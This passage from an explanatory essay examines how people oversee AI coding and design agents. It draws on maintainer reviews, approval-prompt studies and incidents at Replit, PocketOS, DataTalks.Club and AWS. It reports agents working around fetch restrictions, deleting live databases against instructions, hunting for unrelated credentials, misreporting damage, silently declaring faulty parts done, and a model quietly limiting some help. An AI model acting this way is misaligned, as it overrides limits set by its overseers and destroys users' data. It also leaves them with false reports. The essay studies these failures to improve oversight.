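They also doubted that asking people to repeat instructions back would help much. Gary's assistant would have mentioned the handouts only if she had been unsure about them, and in that case she would have asked. They thought Gary could best have avoided the problem by explaining that he wanted the audience in Vienna to get everything the audience in Scotland had. The shop's engineer could likewise tell the agent that no customer may pay twice for one order. That would give the agent a reason to look for something like a reference number, even if the engineer had forgotten about it. Teams seldom write such reasons down. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions for agents came without a reason.

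## Why an agent's behaviour becomes hard to predict

An engineer who shares every relevant fact with an agent still has to predict what it will do with them. Reviewers don't have time to examine everything closely, so they use their predictions to decide where to look. They also use them to judge when to worry, for example when they expected thirty new lines and the agent wrote three hundred.

Suppose 10 of every 100 changes at the shop contain an error, reviewers have time to read 20 of the 100 carefully, and a careful reading always finds the error. If they choose the 20 at random, they will find two errors on average. But suppose 20 of the changes are to payment code, and those contain eight of the ten errors. Reviewers who know that the agent struggles with payments can read those 20 instead and find eight.

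### Adaptable machines and surprised pilots

When the payment company's test server is down, an agent that looks for another way to finish the job is more useful than a script that predictably stops, but the engineer can no longer say in advance what the agent will do. Klein and colleagues argued more generally in 2004 that an agent's intelligence and autonomy work directly against people's confidence that they can predict it. They added that when a system keeps adapting to its operator's way of working, the confusing changes may make the operator reluctant to adapt in return.

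People often predict what a colleague will do by imagining themselves in the colleague's place. Klein and colleagues warned that this does not usually work with machines. For example, an engineer who would never test a change on the live customer database may not think to forbid an agent from doing so.

Airline pilots had already run into this problem. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots used cockpit computers in the 1990s. According to Klein and colleagues' summary of the research, pilots on the most highly automated flight decks often wondered what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods called these moments automation surprises, and the pilots whose software deleted their altitude limits when they switched runways had one.

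Those cockpit computers followed fixed rules, so an engineer with the manual and enough time could have worked out what they would do. The pilots were surprised because the rules were complicated and the displays showed little about which rules were active. Coding agents can be just as hard to follow, and no manual sets out what they will do.

### What passing tests predict

Many teams use test results to predict whether a change is acceptable. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, checked how well this works. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives an agent a real issue from an open-source project and grades the result with tests. METR asked four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The maintainers decided whether to accept each one or request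 changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, but in others the change broke other code or did not fix the issue.

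Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. When METR's maintainers looked at a small set of failed changes covering 27 issues, the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one issue. In this sample, a failed test was good evidence that something was wrong, but a pass was much weaker evidence that the change was acceptable.

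The agents had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so the result does not show that they couldn't produce acceptable work. The maintainers also reviewed the changes without the automated checks they normally use. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI-written changes easier to accept.

Newer models may do better. The most recent one in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Across the five models, scores from the automatic grader rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers. But the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, among only the models that led the field when they came out. The study therefore gives little indication of whether the gap has since widened or closed.

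### Similar tasks, repeated runs and new versions

An agent can handle one task well and fail at another that looks just like it. In METR's sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 of 95 mostly small issues from the same three projects. An engineer who knew this pass rate would expect the agent to fail about a third of such tasks, but would not know which ones. METR did not examine whether experienced users could have predicted the failures.

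The same agent can also behave differently when it repeats a task, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

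A short trial can easily miss misbehaviour. Someone who watched three of the 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary coding, because the testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Some of the variation may also have come from differences in how they set up the runs.

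A team may learn an agent's weaknesses over several months and then find that a new model has different ones. METR compared the reasons why successive Claude models failed:

| New model | Change from the model before |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Maintainers accepted many more changes, but also found more that passed the tests without working properly |
| Claude Opus 4 | Maintainers accepted few additional changes, but many failures were now only about code quality, where earlier ones had failed the tests |
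| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code quality improved |

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, a reviewer who had learned to rely on the tests with 3.5 would have needed to check more carefully whether the code worked, even though 3.7 was the better model.

Companies can also change a model's behaviour on purpose. In June 2026, Anthropic faced criticism because its new model, Claude Fable 5, limited its help with developing advanced AI models and did not tell users. Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Few engineering teams would have encountered the restriction, but those that did could not have known whether a poor answer came from the restriction or from the limits of the model's ability. Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8.

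### Workarounds and false reports

When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift. Klein and colleagues describe how the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot nears its limit, and then have to take over late and unprepared. An agent that works around a problem without mentioning it can leave an engineer in the same position. Klein and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, an alarm with a fixed threshold, will usually trigger too early or too late.

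Agents can also work around limits that people set deliberately. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. For example, it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) explains that most of the cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

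People use restrictions to predict where an agent will stop. An engineer who blocks access to a website expects the agent to report that it could not read the page. If the agent finds another route, the engineer may never learn that the restriction failed.

Such workarounds seem to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, puts them at less than 0.01% of the model's responses. But an agent may produce hundreds of responses during one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, each task took 200 responses, and workarounds occurred independently, about 2% of tasks would include one. The real share could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and workarounds may cluster in a few difficult tasks.

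An agent's account of its own work can also be wrong. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune reported, based on his social media posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

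Lemkin therefore could not rely on either the agent's instructions or its description of the damage. When questioned, the agent said it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. This explanation is also generated text, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode. Separating the databases limits the damage an unexpected command can do, but it does not make the agent's next command easier to predict.

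It is hard to say how often agents report work they have not done. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, "clearly dishonest" behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, but an agent can also be wrong without any sign of dishonesty. Some changes in METR's study passed every test without fixing the issue, so an agent relying on those tests would have reported success. Anthropic has also described cases of agents hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. These cases help testers know what to look for, but they do not measure how common such behaviour is in everyday work.

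### Whether experience and better models solve the problem

Engineers who work with an agent every day learn its habits. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that users mostly adapt to their agents, for instance by learning to phrase requests in ways the agents understand. They would prefer agents to adapt more to users, and they cite several studies in which agents were hard to control or predict over time.

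Experts can also arrange the work so that they have less to predict. Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four highly experienced engineers who had used coding agents since the early days. They carefully chose what an agent could see and set safe limits on where it could run. Klein and colleagues had recommended something similar, arguing that an agent is more predictable in the actions that explicit policies cover.

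Learning an agent's habits taught Lemkin to check what it told him, but he still did not expect to be able to predict a deletion. He told Fortune that even if he had known more about AI's unreliability beforehand, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

Newer models are also more reliable. The notes on Mythos Preview list a total failure rate of 0.8% in one evaluation, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the November 2025 gain in reliability. But the result depends heavily on the test. In another evaluation, where testers had written the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. An engineer who knew only the 0.8% figure would have been badly prepared for the second situation.

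Greater reliability reduces the number of failures, but the ones that remain may be harder to anticipate. Suppose that the shop's agent improves until only 2 changes in 100 contain an error. It no longer has particular trouble with payments, and the remaining errors are spread evenly across the code. The reviewers still have time to read 20 changes carefully:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 changes | 10 | 2 |
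| Errors in the 20 changes that reviewers read | 8 | 0.4 |
| Errors that escape | 2 | 1.6 |

The agent makes 80% fewer errors, but only 20% fewer get past the reviewers. The reviewers are as attentive as before, and if their attention dropped as errors became rare, more errors would get through. If the remaining errors were still concentrated in payment code, the reviewers would catch most of them and the shop would get nearly the full benefit of the agent's improvement.

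The remaining errors may be more scattered, because developers can reproduce a failure that follows a clear pattern and train the next model to avoid it, and a team can write a rule against it. Engineers also have fewer examples to learn from. In 50 tasks, an agent that fails one time in five produces about ten failures to compare, while one that fails one time in fifty produces about one. These are arguments rather than measurements, and some agents may keep a familiar weakness through several versions.

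Rare failures can also share a cause that is obvious only afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The company's first search missed one case because it overlooked some transcripts of tests with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, most from other kinds of work, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no further cases as serious.

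All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Checking it beforehand would have warned the testers better than any average failure rate for the model.

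## When people can no longer stop or redirect an agent in time

Noticing an error helps only if someone can still act on it. A reviewer at the shop who spots the missing reference number before the release can ask for a change before any customer is affected. Once the retry is live, the team has until the payment server next slows down to fix it, which could be ten minutes or a month. Agents that run commands can leave people even less time, because a command can delete the table of orders within seconds.

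The third factor in oversight is the share of noticed errors that people correct in time. That share depends on how much time they have, how much they need, and what means they have to stop or redirect the agent.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time from the start of an action until it becomes irreversible. People can correct the action only if

intervention window > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

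Suppose the shop's agent is clearing old test orders out of the database and selects some real ones by mistake. The deletion takes 20 seconds. The engineer in charge looks back at the agent's window after two minutes, spends three more working out that the orders are real, and needs ten seconds to stop the agent. Even an engineer who did all this ten times as fast would take 31 seconds, which is too late. If the database kept deleted orders for 48 hours, the original engineer could still restore them.

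People can need more time to stop or redirect an agent as agents do more of the work. An engineer who runs five agents takes longer to notice what one of them is doing, and an engineer who has lost track of the code takes longer to understand it.

Most agent actions leave people plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million agent actions taken through the company's public API and classed only 0.8% as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions without seeing the full context of each one. At that rate, about four of the 500 actions an agent might take in an afternoon would be irreversible, although such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

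### What each means of direction assumes

People can direct an agent before, during and after its work:

| Means | When people use it | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Before the work | Can foresee what the agent might do wrong |
| Plan approval | Before the first action | Can see what is wrong with the plan or missing from it |
| Permission prompts | Before each action | Reads every request and can tell what the command will do |
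| Interruption | During an action | Is watching, and understands quickly enough |
| Limits on credentials | Before the work, with effect throughout | Knows what each password or key permits, and which ones the agent can reach |
| Reversal | After an action | Notices the harm before the chance to undo it ends |

Instructions are the easiest way to restrict an agent, but on their own they don't force it to comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

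A permission prompt gives people time to intervene, because the agent waits for an answer. The shop's engineer could take an hour to check which orders the agent had selected. But the prompt may not contain what the engineer needs to know. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere, for instance in what the agent did ten minutes earlier.

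People usually have little time to interrupt an agent. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, so an engineer who leaves to make coffee will usually return to find the agent has stopped. About one in a thousand stretches of work lasted over 45 minutes, and few people would watch closely for that long.

Credential limits are the only one of these methods that works while nobody is paying attention, but someone has to set them correctly beforehand.

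### How prompts become routine approvals

Claude Code originally asked users before running most commands. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 99 in 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all commands. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they give plans more thought. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

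Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Research on automation complacency would predict this decline, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

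The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so engineers protecting their own systems might do better. But real dangers are often less obvious than those in the experiment. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing the prompts.

The replacement, called auto mode, has a second AI model check each action that might do harm. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding the human approver would have raised the total blocked to 943 and still let 110 through.

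In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most subscribers. Users now get a prompt mainly when the agent asks for approval, or when auto mode's check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, auto mode let 17% through. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

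Many users had already switched off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do (some reports involved both). People write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the figures do not show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

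Treating these habits as informed choices is risky. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission decisions. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so tools should not treat it as a stable preference. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. An engineer who refuses one command to delete orders probably doesn't want the agent to find another way to delete them.

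Reducing the number of approval prompts does not necessarily make people more careful with the rest. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unrequested actions that this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

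The main reason was that people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically. Engineers may know better than these people which actions to forbid, but they could just as easily put off the decision until they are busy.

### Supervising less, or supervising by exception

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

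Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something looks wrong. Without approval prompts, they can stop a bad command only by interrupting, which a new user who refuses the command at the prompt doesn't need to do. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

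But experienced users may be supervising less. Even they leave 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those needed an interruption. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, but 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone.

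The figures fit both interpretations, and both can be true of the same person in the same evening. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to plant harmful actions in the sessions of experienced users who have prompts switched off, and measure how many the users stop before the damage becomes permanent. Anthropic's experiment with testers measured only what people do when they are shown a prompt.

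### Grigorev's course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record, the state file, of what it manages. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and his later interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* give this sequence:

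| Time | What happened | Grigorev's control |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | The agent advises keeping the new website separate from the course platform. Grigorev declines, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. | Full |
| About 10 p.m. | Terraform lists about a hundred things to create instead of five or six. With permission prompts off, the agent starts creating them while he is still wondering why. | He interrupts, but some already exist |
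| Next | He tells the agent to delete only the new items, leave production alone and show him the list first. | Depends on his instructions |
| During the clean-up | He copies over the state file from his old computer. The agent puts it in the working folder, so Terraform now manages the live course platform. | Lost, because he does not notice |
| About 11 p.m. | The agent turns to "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. He sees this and lets it run. | He could stop it, but sees no reason to |
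| 10 p.m. the next day | Amazon finishes restoring the database from a copy that he could not see. | Depends on Amazon |

Grigorev stepped in only when something looked wrong. This partly worked the first time, when he saw the hundred items, suspected a problem and stopped the agent. The second time, he believed that Terraform was tracking only the new items, so deleting them all at once seemed sensible.

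More time to step in would have helped Grigorev only if he had used it to check the state file. An ordinary permission prompt might not have helped, because "terraform destroy" looks the same whichever state file it uses. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes", and that list would have included the database. But by Grigorev's account, the command ran with automatic approval.

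He had also counted on being able to restore the database from its nightly backups, but deleting the database deleted them too. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he concluded he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it make and execute the changes end to end had removed the safety checks. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

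### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent from the coding company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, working in a test environment on 24 April 2026. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what followed:

1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
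2. It searched for a token, a string that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.
3. It sent Railway one command, which deleted the live database. Crane gives the time as nine seconds.
4. Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive in public.

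Someone watching the screen would have had those nine seconds to read the command, realise that a string of letters and digits identified the live database, and stop the agent. The last realistic chance to redirect it came earlier, when it began looking for a token. Crane does not say whether Cursor asked for approval before running commands. The project's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless a user requested them, and the agent later produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. The confession is no better evidence of the cause than the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked.

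Railway could have given Crane far more time. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab says that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Crane needed at most ten minutes to notice and raise the alarm, which was too slow to stop a deletion through the programming interface but would have left him almost two days to undo one made through the website. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

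Railway also recovered the data, but too late for the customers who arrived on the Saturday after the deletion to collect cars for which the rental companies had no bookings. Crane spent that day reconstructing records from payment histories and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates the news of the recovery to 27 April, by which time PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup.

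### Kiro and the AWS outage

Less is known about a 13-hour outage in mid-December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four unnamed people said that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

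Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, but in this case it had its operator's broader permissions.

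According to the employees, people lost the ability to direct Kiro when the engineers left it to work alone, while Amazon traces the loss to an earlier moment, when someone gave the engineer's role too much access. Both can be true. In their accounts, neither side says how much time passed between Kiro's choice and the deletion, or whether anyone saw the plan first, so it is impossible to tell how long people had to intervene.

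The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

### Whether these are ordinary access-control failures

Amazon's argument explains much about all three cases. In each, the agent was able to delete live systems that its task did not require it to delete. Security engineers have long advised giving every person and program only the access they need, and following that advice would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. People also accidentally deleted live databases long before coding agents existed.

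Grigorev drew a similar lesson from a post he described to Rootly, in which an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command wrote a Python program that did the same thing. He concluded that an agent should have no access to a live system at all, because it can get around a block on any particular command.

However, it can be hard to give an agent only the access it needs. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which kind to choose. Narrower tokens existed, but The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* points out that even the narrowest could do anything within one environment. A token created to change web addresses in the live system could therefore also delete the live database.

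The argument also leaves out how often somebody, or something, uses the excess access. The number of destructive accidents is roughly

actions × share that would be destructive × share of those that permissions allow × share of those that nobody stops

Amazon's point is about the third term. An overly broad role can cause no harm for years if the engineer who holds it types 100 commands a day and knows which ones to avoid. If an agent with the same role is just as careful but runs 2,000 commands a day, accidents become 20 times as frequent. Amazon is right that "the same issue" could occur with manual action, but it would occur much less often.

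Agents may also attempt destructive actions more often than people do. Few engineers with a credentials problem would search unrelated files for somebody else's token. In one case from Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff, an agent searched configuration files for other tokens after a login error. In another, an agent tried to cancel a job because the job's name was the closest match to the one the user meant. There is no good public comparison of the two rates, so the size of any difference is unknown.

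Grigorev said he would never have unpacked his live state file into the folder and then run the destroy command by hand, because he knew what that would do. Doing each step himself would have kept him aware of which file was in use. He lost that knowledge when he delegated the steps, although his permissions stayed the same.

Access controls also don't check whether an action is what the user intended. Salerno and colleagues ask for tools that distinguish what an agent may do from what the user wanted it to do. Grigorev was entitled to delete his own database, so a system that checked only his permissions would have allowed the deletion. The shop's retry needs no special access either. The agent edits a file it is supposed to edit, a reviewer approves the change, and the payment system charges customers twice using the correct permissions.

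## AI agents in mechanical, hardware and chip design

The online shop can replace its faulty retry code within an hour of finding the fault, but a company that has made 10,000 faulty brackets has to scrap them or send people out to replace the ones already in customers' machines. After manufacture, correction is expensive or comes too late. Engineers often have weeks to correct a design before manufacture, far longer than they may have with an agent that is already running.

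Companies that make physical products have long divided their work into stages that end in a sign-off, a formal decision that the design meets its requirements and can move on. According to *ChipBench* (2026), chip companies employ one to five verification engineers for every design engineer, and are cautious about AI because a design bug can cost billions of dollars.

Formal stages in chip design still miss errors. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first manufactured chips, and 75% ran late. These figures are rough because a vendor sponsored the survey and the companies reported their own results.

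Research on how people oversee design agents is much more limited than research on coding agents. A coding study by He and colleagues used company records on 802 developers, whereas the most detailed field case in engineering design covers two engineers and one task. Most other recent design studies test the agents but not the people who check them.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that redesigned a magnesium stent by changing about 1,650 values in its computer-aided design (CAD) model. The agent was allowed 15 simulations, and it reduced the strain measure it was optimising by a third for $19 in model fees. An engineer can hardly review that many values one by one, so they have to judge the design largely by its simulation results.

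### A lighter bracket that passes its simulation

In a hypothetical example, a bracket holds a 4 kg pump. An engineer asks an agent to make the bracket lighter and supplies a simulation that the new design must pass. The simulation applies a steady load of 400 newtons, about ten times the pump's weight. The agent makes the bracket's plate 24% thinner, and the new design passes.

The load case, which is the set of forces that the simulation applies, leaves out vibration. The pump turns 3,000 times a minute, so any imbalance shakes the bracket 50 times a second. The bracket also has a natural frequency, at which it would swing if somebody struck it:

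f = (1 / 2π) × √(k / m)

Here k is the bracket's stiffness and m is the mass it carries. A plate's bending stiffness is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so the thinner plate is only 44% as stiff as the original. If stiffness falls from 900 to 395 newtons per millimetre, the natural frequency falls from about 75 cycles a second to 50, which matches the pump's frequency.

Small pushes at the natural frequency build up into large movements, as they do on a playground swing. The bracket multiplies the shaking force by

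1 / √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²]

where r is the pump's frequency divided by the natural frequency, and ζ measures how quickly the swinging dies away. With ζ at 0.02, the old bracket multiplies the force by 1.8 and the new one by 25. An imbalance of 20 N therefore loads the old bracket with 36 N and the new one with 500 N, 180,000 times an hour. The new bracket will probably crack.

| Check | Does it catch the fault? | What the checker must know |
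|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the simulation | No, the bracket passes again | Nothing that would help |
| Measuring the finished part against the CAD model | No, they match | Nothing that would help |
| Reviewing the load case | Yes, if the reviewer looks for missing loads | That the 4 kg mass is a running pump |
| Calculating the natural frequency | Yes | The pump's mass and speed |
| Shaking a prototype | Yes, if the test includes 50 cycles a second with the right mass attached | The pump's mass and speed |
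| Customers' use | Yes, when brackets crack | Nothing, but replacement is now expensive |

Reviewing the load case takes the least effort of the checks that work, but the reviewer must notice something missing from a report in which everything has passed. The original designer may have chosen the thicker plate because of vibration from the pump. If nobody recorded that reason, the extra metal looks like waste. A capable agent might calculate the natural frequency unasked, because vibration is a standard concern near rotating machinery, but it cannot tell that anything rotates from a load case that lists only "4 kg".

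More simulation helps catch other faults. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) notes that checks of shape and appearance miss problems such as insufficient clearance or an invalid load path. Its agents also received results from finite-element analysis, which calculates how a part responds to forces by dividing it into small pieces. In one case, this feedback led the agents to correct hidden density and mass errors in a spacecraft panel whose exterior hardly changed. The same analysis would help with the bracket only if somebody had included vibration.

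### Agents that call a wrong part finished

Agents can also get a part's shape wrong. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four AI models on 13 tasks involving simple parts such as washers, flanges and brackets. The models wrote CAD code, and a program measured each result against the written specification.

When the models wrote the code once and handed it over, they declared the part finished in 153 of 156 attempts. In 33 of those, the code produced no valid part, which an engineer would notice at once. In another 22, or 14% of all attempts, the part looked plausible but failed at least one requirement. One plate, for example, had holes that stopped 5 mm into 8 mm of material.

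The researchers then made each model look at measurements of its final part before it could declare the part finished. Silent failures fell to five in 156, and the share of correct declarations rose from 64% to 96%. In a further test, the models got the same measurements but could still declare success on code they had just changed. They had 14 silent failures, and only 68% of their declarations were correct. The difference in silent failures between the two tests could be due to chance, but the difference in correct declarations is too large for that.

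A measurement helps only if the model acts on it. One model's measurements showed that the hole through a sleeve was 15 mm long instead of 30 mm. The model mentioned the problem in its final message but still declared the part done.

Adding a separate AI checker, built on the same model as the designer, reduced silent failures to four. But this setup produced no more correct parts than a single attempt, and the checker withheld approval from 11 correct parts.

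Thirteen of the 31 silent failures across the three arrangements came from one task, an L-shaped bracket. Its specification gave a base of 60 by 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick, without stating whether the wall stood inside the 40 mm or added to it. The grading program counted the wall as inside the 40 mm, but a mechanical engineer on the research team assumed it was additional. Excluding this task, the silent failure rate was 11% for single attempts and 1% for models that had to look at the measurements first.

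Rodrigues and colleagues concede that a machinist or inspector would catch many of these faults, for instance when a bolt would not go through. But some factories work directly from the CAD model, so an inspector would compare the part with the same faulty model and find that they match. Most of the faults were in internal features, which people easily overlook on a screen. The researchers did not test whether engineers would notice the faults, and stronger AI models than the four they used are now available.

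### Two engineers at a jet-engine supplier

*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) reports the field case with two engineers. GKN Aerospace's engines division, based in Sweden, makes jet-engine components. To check that a component is strong enough, the division's engineers first convert the loads they receive from the engine's manufacturer into a form their own software can use. The researchers gave this conversion task to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6.

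The data differed from the previous delivery in four ways. A new file format and new names for the attachment points would have made an ordinary script or a later simulation fail visibly. The loads were also now in imperial units, and the manufacturer wanted one set of forces multiplied by 1.04. Missing either of these changes could have led to wrong results without any error message. An experienced engineer might notice loads that were wrong by a factor of four, but a missing 4% would be very hard to see.

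One engineer, who was used to working with agents, approved a seven-step plan and inspected the script and results at the end. The other, who was new to agents, asked for one step at a time and checked each result. Both finished with the same correct files, and the agent succeeded in ten separate test runs.

Ten successes in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that the agent's success rate is at least 74%. An agent with a 74% success rate would still succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The researchers calculate that showing a rate of at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row, and at least 99% would take 299.

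Because the agent made no mistakes, the case also cannot show whether either style of supervision would have caught one. The company's written procedure left out steps that experienced engineers had been filling in from their own knowledge, and these had to be added while the researchers developed the system. Engineers still check and approve the results under the company's existing quality process. The first author works for GKN. The task involved only text and data, with no CAD.

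### When a chip design passes its checks

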